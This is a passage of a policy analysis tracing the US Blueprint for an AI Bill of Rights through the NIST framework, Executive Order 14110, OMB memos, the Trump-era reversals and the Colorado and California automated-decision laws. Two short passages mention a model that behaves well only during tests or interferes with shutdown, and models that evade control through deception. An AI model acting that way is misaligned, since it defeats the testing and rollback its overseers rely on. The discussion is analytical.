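The Chamber was also right that auditors lacked agreed standards, though OSTP had presented its expectations as a basis for developing those standards. The Chamber's letter quoted the Blueprint less fairly, joining two separate passages about "unfiltered access to the full system" and leaving out the Blueprint's condition that access should be consistent with privacy, security and intellectual property law. Engler took the opposite view from the Chamber on data privacy, considering data collection inseparable from the harms that algorithms cause.

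The Chamber then tried to find out whether agencies were already treating the Blueprint as policy. In February 2023, it asked six federal agencies for records under the Freedom of Information Act, according to its *U.S. Chamber Submits FOIA Requests to Force AI Bill of Rights Transparency* (2023). That August, it sent further requests to OSTP and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. In *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness*, the Chamber's executive vice president, Tom Quaadman, objected to calls for the White House to make the Blueprint mandatory and pointed out that OSTP had called it a white paper.

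Lage and colleagues' findings suggest that little such hardening had occurred in the departments by then. The Chamber's concern about purchasing was still reasonable, because the White House had promised a new policy on buying AI. Johnson had identified government purchasing as one of the few ways the Blueprint could have an effect.

The Chamber wanted voluntary, risk-based guidance of the kind being developed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, WRAL TechWire reported. Congress had ordered NIST to write an AI Risk Management Framework. NIST worked on public drafts from July 2021 and published the final version on 26 January 2023. The framework explains how organisations can map, measure, manage and govern the risks of AI, and describes the qualities of a trustworthy system, such as reliability, safety, security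 and fairness. Like the Blueprint, it is not legally binding. The main difference is that NIST wrote for the organisation managing a risk, while OSTP framed its principles around the person who might be harmed.

On 19 January, a week before the framework was final, two Republican House committee chairmen, Frank Lucas and James Comer, wrote to Prabhakar. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP's AI Bill of Rights* reported that they saw conflicts between the Blueprint and the framework on "fundamental issues", including the definition of AI and the principles of trustworthiness. They also asked whether OSTP had coordinated with NIST, according to ExecutiveGov.

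Nelson (2023), in *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson at the Launch of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, called the Blueprint and the NIST framework complementary. OSTP had given extensive advice on the framework, and NIST had helped with the Blueprint, which dealt with "one critical category of risks", those to the public's rights. In a written reply that FedScoop obtained and reported in *White House science adviser defends 'conflicting' AI frameworks released by Biden admin*, Prabhakar added that the definitions could not contradict each other because the Blueprint does not define AI. She also noted that both documents protect intellectual property when outsiders examine a system. Lucas was not satisfied and said that any discrepancies could confuse industry.

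Prabhakar was right about the definition, but companies could still have found the difference inconvenient. A firm that scores customers with a simple spreadsheet might reasonably decide that NIST's AI framework does not apply to it, while the Blueprint would cover the spreadsheet. The firm would have more systems to check, but it could still follow both documents. OSTP's insistence on fully transparent models in high-risk settings is a more substantive difference, because it is stricter than NIST's general aim of explainability. EPIC (2023) recommended measures from both documents in its comments to OSTP on a national AI strategy.

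### Present harms and advanced AI

OSTP drew its examples mostly from hiring, credit, policing, health care and government benefits. None involves someone using AI to cause mass casualties, or operators losing control of an AI system. This partly reflects the project's origins. When Northeastern Global News asked Nelson what had prompted the project, she pointed to the administration's "big tech accountability agenda".

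In October 2022, Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that what counted as AI "could change by November, 2022". ChatGPT was released that November. In August 2023, an OSTP spokesperson told FedScoop that voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies built on the Blueprint and the NIST framework.

People whose main concern is advanced AI seem to have written little about the Blueprint. One exception is *Summary of the AI Bill of Rights and Policy Implications*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss catastrophic risks from AI. Its author was new to AI governance and spent about eight hours on it, so it hardly represents the field's views. The author searched the Blueprint for language that could support policies against existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and did not attack OSTP.

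The author considered the principle on safe and effective systems by far the most useful for this purpose. The principle on explanation might justify research into how models work internally, but the other three offered little. The author found support in the Blueprint for government regulation, internal company safeguards and audits, but almost none for licensing AI developers, controlling computer hardware, changing liability law or funding research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend).

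The post also noted that OSTP's appendix of examples omits generative systems such as GPT, even though GPT-3 already existed. But the Blueprint does include generative systems under its first principle, where OSTP discusses apps that use AI to create fake nude images of real people.

In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, Nelson (2023) argued for acting on present harms. She told senators that the risks might get worse, "but we know they're already affecting us today", and cited wrongful imprisonment, refused mortgages and lost jobs. She urged Congress to legislate and argued that regulation can encourage innovation, as the Clean Air Act did with catalytic converters. Her list of points on which people already agreed included the substance of all five principles, and added that AI should work for national security and that the United States should set international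 standards.

In 2025, according to BigDATAwire, Nelson again said the context for the Blueprint was people who had lost medical care, housing or jobs because of faulty algorithms. She has also adopted the vocabulary of advanced AI. The University of Oxford's *Accelerating AI Ethics* (2025) introduced her as developing "thick alignment", a richer and more inclusive version of alignment.

There are good practical reasons to start with present harms. Agencies already have powers over credit and employment, and researchers can measure the failures, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the health care algorithm. Practices such as testing a system before launch and withdrawing it if it fails are useful against other dangers too. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on learning from past cases, while someone who fears a catastrophe wants safeguards before the first one happens.

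### Would it cover a model that could help build a weapon?

A chatbot that could guide a user through making a biological weapon would count as an automated system because it uses computation to interact with people. No such chatbot existed in 2022, but the appendix also covers systems that "may not yet exist". The second part of the scope test, which concerns effects on the public, is harder to apply. OSTP lists "safety" among critical resources and services. Its examples of systems that affect community safety are traffic control, the electrical grid, smart city technology and industrial emissions, where a failure could hurt many people at once. The chatbot fits this category, although OSTP clearly had other kinds of systems in mind.

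The Blueprint would then ask the company not to design a system with a "reasonably foreseeable possibility of endangering your safety or the safety of your community". Before launch, the company should look for risks from "purposeful misuse", including risks to people who never use the product. OSTP had smaller cases in mind, such as stalkers who track their victims with a device made for finding lost keys, but the same reasoning applies to weapons. If the company found that its chatbot could endanger people in this way, it should not release the chatbot until it could reduce the risk. It should also let independent evaluators examine the system, and change or withdraw it if the danger emerged later.

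Read literally, the foreseeability rule is very strict, because almost any capable general-purpose model has some foreseeable dangerous use. In practice, the company would decide which dangers were foreseeable and when it had done enough about them. OSTP sets no level of danger at which development must stop. Its usual benchmark, the performance of the people a system replaces, is little help in deciding how much weapons advice a model may give. Withdrawing a model also works only while the company controls it. If the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people could keep running their own copies.

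The Blueprint is less suited to dealing with loss of control. OSTP expects organisations to test a system in realistic conditions and to return to an earlier version if it fails. A model that behaved well only during tests, or that interfered with attempts to shut it down, could defeat both safeguards. OSTP also wants people to monitor systems directly in case automated monitoring falls short. They might catch some of this behaviour, but only if they knew to look for it.

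## From white paper to binding rules and back, 2023 to 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, a year after OSTP published the Blueprint. The order led to rules that turned some of OSTP's advice into duties for federal agencies. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later. By then Colorado had passed a law that applied similar ideas to private companies.

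### What Executive Order 14110 took from the Blueprint and what it added

The order's official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), names the Blueprint as one of the steps on civil rights that the administration would build on. A later passage had more practical effect. It told the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, these were to include six practices "derived from" the Blueprint and the NIST framework:

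- consulting the public
- assessing the quality of data
- assessing and reducing disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination
- giving notice that AI is in use
- monitoring systems after launch
- offering human review and a remedy after an adverse decision.

This is better evidence of influence than anything Lage and colleagues found in the departments' records, although NIST also deserves some of the credit. The list left out the option of refusing an automated system and set no limits on collecting data. The order dealt with privacy separately.

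The executive order also addressed dangers that OSTP had barely considered. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to build biological or other weapons, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control through deception. Under the Defense Production Act, the Commerce Department had to require developers of such models to report their training plans, their measures for protecting model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its flaws.

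Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. This threshold would exclude the welfare office's spreadsheet, which the Blueprint covers, but could apply to a powerful model before anyone had used it.

### Binding rules for federal agencies

OMB carried out the instruction on 28 March 2024 with *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum usually known by its number, M-24-10. The memorandum required agencies to adopt the minimum practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI in question. Agencies had to assess the AI's likely effects, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team evaluate it.

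Agencies had further duties when they used AI that affected people's rights. They had to check whether a model could use other data as a proxy for a protected trait, compare its performance across demographic groups, and correct disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, they had to stop using the AI to make decisions. They also had to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, such as a refusal of benefits. Where practicable, people could appeal to a human or opt out. For example, DataGuidance reported that travellers would be able to refuse facial recognition at airports.

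The opt-out did not apply to AI used only to deal with fraud or cybersecurity incidents or to conduct criminal investigations. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive it if the human alternative would be less fair. The waiver was a sensible addition, because OSTP usually treats the human as the safeguard, but some human decision-makers are more biased than the software.

M-24-10 was narrower than the Blueprint in several ways. It applied only when the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action, while the Blueprint also covers tools that only help with one. M-24-10 covered even very simple statistical models, but not systems that follow only rules written by people. The welfare office's spreadsheet, with its fixed scores and cut-off, would probably not have been covered. OMB also did not require fully transparent models in high-risk settings, and accepted that an exact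 explanation of an AI decision may be technically impossible.

OMB was stricter than OSTP on policing. The memorandum from OMB's director, Shalanda Young, gave federal law enforcement no general exemption, although it excluded national security systems and its minimum practices did not bind the intelligence agencies. Investigators could delay notice that they had used AI, and OMB suggested they might give it before a defendant's trial. Jerome Greco's clients in New York never got that notice, though the memorandum would not have bound the city's police.

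Agencies could postpone the duties by asking OMB for an extension of up to a year for a particular use. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. That second ground left a lot to the agency's judgement. The officer had to justify each waiver in writing and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary where the law allowed.

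### The reversal under President Trump

President Trump revoked Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (CounselStack). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025).

M-24-10 remained in force until 3 April 2025, when OMB's new director, Russell Vought, replaced it with M-25-21. By then, M-24-10's minimum practices had been mandatory for about four months, and agencies with an extension may never have had to comply. OMB had to replace the memorandum because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required it to issue guidance. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the new memorandum, gave agencies 365 days to document compliance with a shorter list of practices.

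| Blueprint principle | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Impact assessment, realistic testing, independent evaluation, monitoring; consultation with affected communities | Impact assessment with independent review, testing before launch, monitoring; an option for the public to give feedback | Mostly survived; consultation weaker |
| Algorithmic discrimination protections | Check for proxies, compare groups, correct disparities, stop if the risk of unlawful discrimination remains too high | Describe data on protected classes, assess effects on civil rights, plan for harms such as unlawful discrimination | Proxy checks and group comparisons dropped; the rest reworded |
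| Data privacy | Assess the quality and origin of data; no general consent rule | Assess data quality and effects on privacy; no general consent rule | Privacy more explicit, but still far short of the Blueprint |
| Notice and explanation | Public inventory, notice to people who use a service, notice of adverse decisions | Public inventory | Individual notices dropped from the minimum practices |
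| Human alternatives, consideration and fallback | Human review, appeal and opt-out, where practicable | Human review and appeal, when appropriate | Appeal survived; general opt-out dropped |

MeriTalk reported that the new memorandum closely followed the Biden administration's guidance, and its structure does. The grounds for waivers are almost identical, and agencies must still stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. The main new exception is for small, temporary pilot programmes, where people should be able to opt in and out "when possible".

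Much of the Blueprint's scope test also survived. Vought defines high-impact AI partly by its effect on civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, on access to things such as education, housing, credit and employment, and on access to critical government resources or services. These criteria closely match the three areas in OSTP's test. The definition adds health and safety, critical infrastructure and valuable government assets.

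The change on discrimination is more serious. Suppose a federal hospital used the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs. Under M-24-10, the hospital would have had to compare the algorithm's performance for Black and white patients. Under M-25-21, it could skip that comparison, although it would still have to consider the effects on civil rights.

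Even the older rule might have missed the bias, since an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed it. OMB offered a better safeguard in a footnote to M-24-10, which advised that the outcome a model predicts should adequately represent the result the agency wants. Vought kept a version of this advice and moved it into the main text, which requires impact assessments to use "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes".

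On 23 April 2025, President Trump also signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability. Under this theory, a neutral rule can be unlawful because it harms a protected group more, even if nobody intended the harm. It matters for algorithms because a model can produce unequal results by accident. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate impact claims under federal employment law, but they are less likely to get help from the agencies whose work on hiring and credit Engler had praised in 2022.

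The administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn the Blueprint, which was nonbinding and so left little to revoke. Officials had to review actions taken under Order 14110, but this did not include the Blueprint, which predates the order by a year. The Blueprint moved to the archive with the rest of the Biden White House website.

Agencies did lose an official recommendation to use the Blueprint. M-24-10 had encouraged them to take additional practices from it and from the NIST framework. The equivalent passage in Vought's memo refers them instead to the principles in Executive Orders 14179 and 13960, the latter from 2020.

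### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado went further than the federal government by regulating private companies. On 17 May 2024, Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205, the first broad state law on high-risk AI. It required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Organisations using the systems also had to set up risk management programmes, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

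The law never took effect. Lawmakers first postponed it from February to 30 June 2026 through a 2025 bill, SB 25B-004 (Braidwood, 2026). Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 and that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189.

Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, after votes of 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado testified in support, even though the new act is much weaker on discrimination. By then the alternative was a law that a court had blocked.

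According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the act applies to technology that processes personal data and uses computation to make, guide or assist a decision about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. That wording is much closer to the Blueprint's "automated system" than to the federal definition of AI. The act applies only if the technology's output materially influences the decision.

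From 1 January 2027, an organisation must give people clear notice that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. The person can correct factual errors in the data and ask for meaningful human review. Developers must document a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations.

These duties cover much of the Blueprint's fourth and fifth principles, but not the option to refuse an automated system. The duty to look for discrimination in advance is gone. Other statutes still prohibit discrimination, and the new act sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and users. But an applicant rejected by a biased model would have to find the bias afterwards, which is the weakness in Daniel Castro's argument that existing law is enough.

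Only the state attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to fix any fixable violation before a lawsuit. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the October draft rules went beyond the statute, and asked for at least 12 months to comply. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. EPIC and two other consumer groups wanted stronger rules.

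As of early December 2026, the act's main duties are due to begin within weeks, though the lawsuit leaves some doubt. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that the lawsuit could delay the new act as well as the old one. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the case was continuing and that enforcement was suspended. However, the court's April order concerned the 2024 law, and on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the starting date.

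California's new rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. They preserve more of the Blueprint's fifth principle, because businesses must generally offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. But the rules apply only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only when software substantially replaces human judgement.

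Suppose a recruiter reads an applicant's automated score, knows how to interpret it, considers the rest of the application and has the authority to ignore the score. California's rules would not apply, but Colorado's act would if the score had more than a trivial effect on the result. California's test addresses automation bias, since simply approving every score does not count as human involvement.

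### The federal push against state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to discourage state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination could force models to produce false results. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

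The order could not by itself preempt, or displace, any state law, because preemption needs a basis in the Constitution, a statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised. The order therefore also called for a proposal to Congress, and in 2026 the White House recommended that Congress create a national framework to override burdensome state laws.

The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Members of Congress have since introduced other preemption bills, but none had displaced the Colorado or California rules by November 2026, when Zweifel-Keegan described companies' duties under both.

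The Justice Department has also supported private lawsuits. In August 2026, it backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). xAI argues that the law, which carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation, restricts free speech. OSTP had used such tools as an example of harm under the Blueprint's first principle.

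On 4 September, the court refused to block the Minnesota law while the case continued. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists xAI's three-month delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm as the main reasons. xAI has appealed. Because the court based its decision mostly on timing, the ruling offers little guidance on how other state AI laws would fare under the First Amendment.

### Other bills of rights

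Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed an AI bill of rights in December 2025 that differed from the Blueprint despite the similar name. His proposal concentrated on parents' control over children's use of chatbots, telling people when they are talking to AI, protecting their names and likenesses, and keeping Chinese AI tools out of state government. It overlapped with the Blueprint on notice and privacy but had no general programme of testing for discrimination. DeSantis proposed it while a Republican president was trying to restrain state AI laws.

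In the Philippines, House Bills 2827 and 3195 also draw on the idea of a bill of rights for AI. Unlike the Blueprint, either bill would have the force of law if the Philippine Congress passed it.

### Voluntary testing of the most capable models

For the most capable models, the federal government relied in 2026 on a voluntary testing framework and an accord with AI companies. Both mainly address dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, not the everyday harms at the centre of the Blueprint. An organisation can guard against those dangers and still neglect everyday harms, because a model that gives no help with building weapons may still rank job applicants unfairly.

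Like the Blueprint, the arrangements have no legal force, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking the law. Order 14110 had been stricter, using the Defense Production Act to require developers to report their red-team results.
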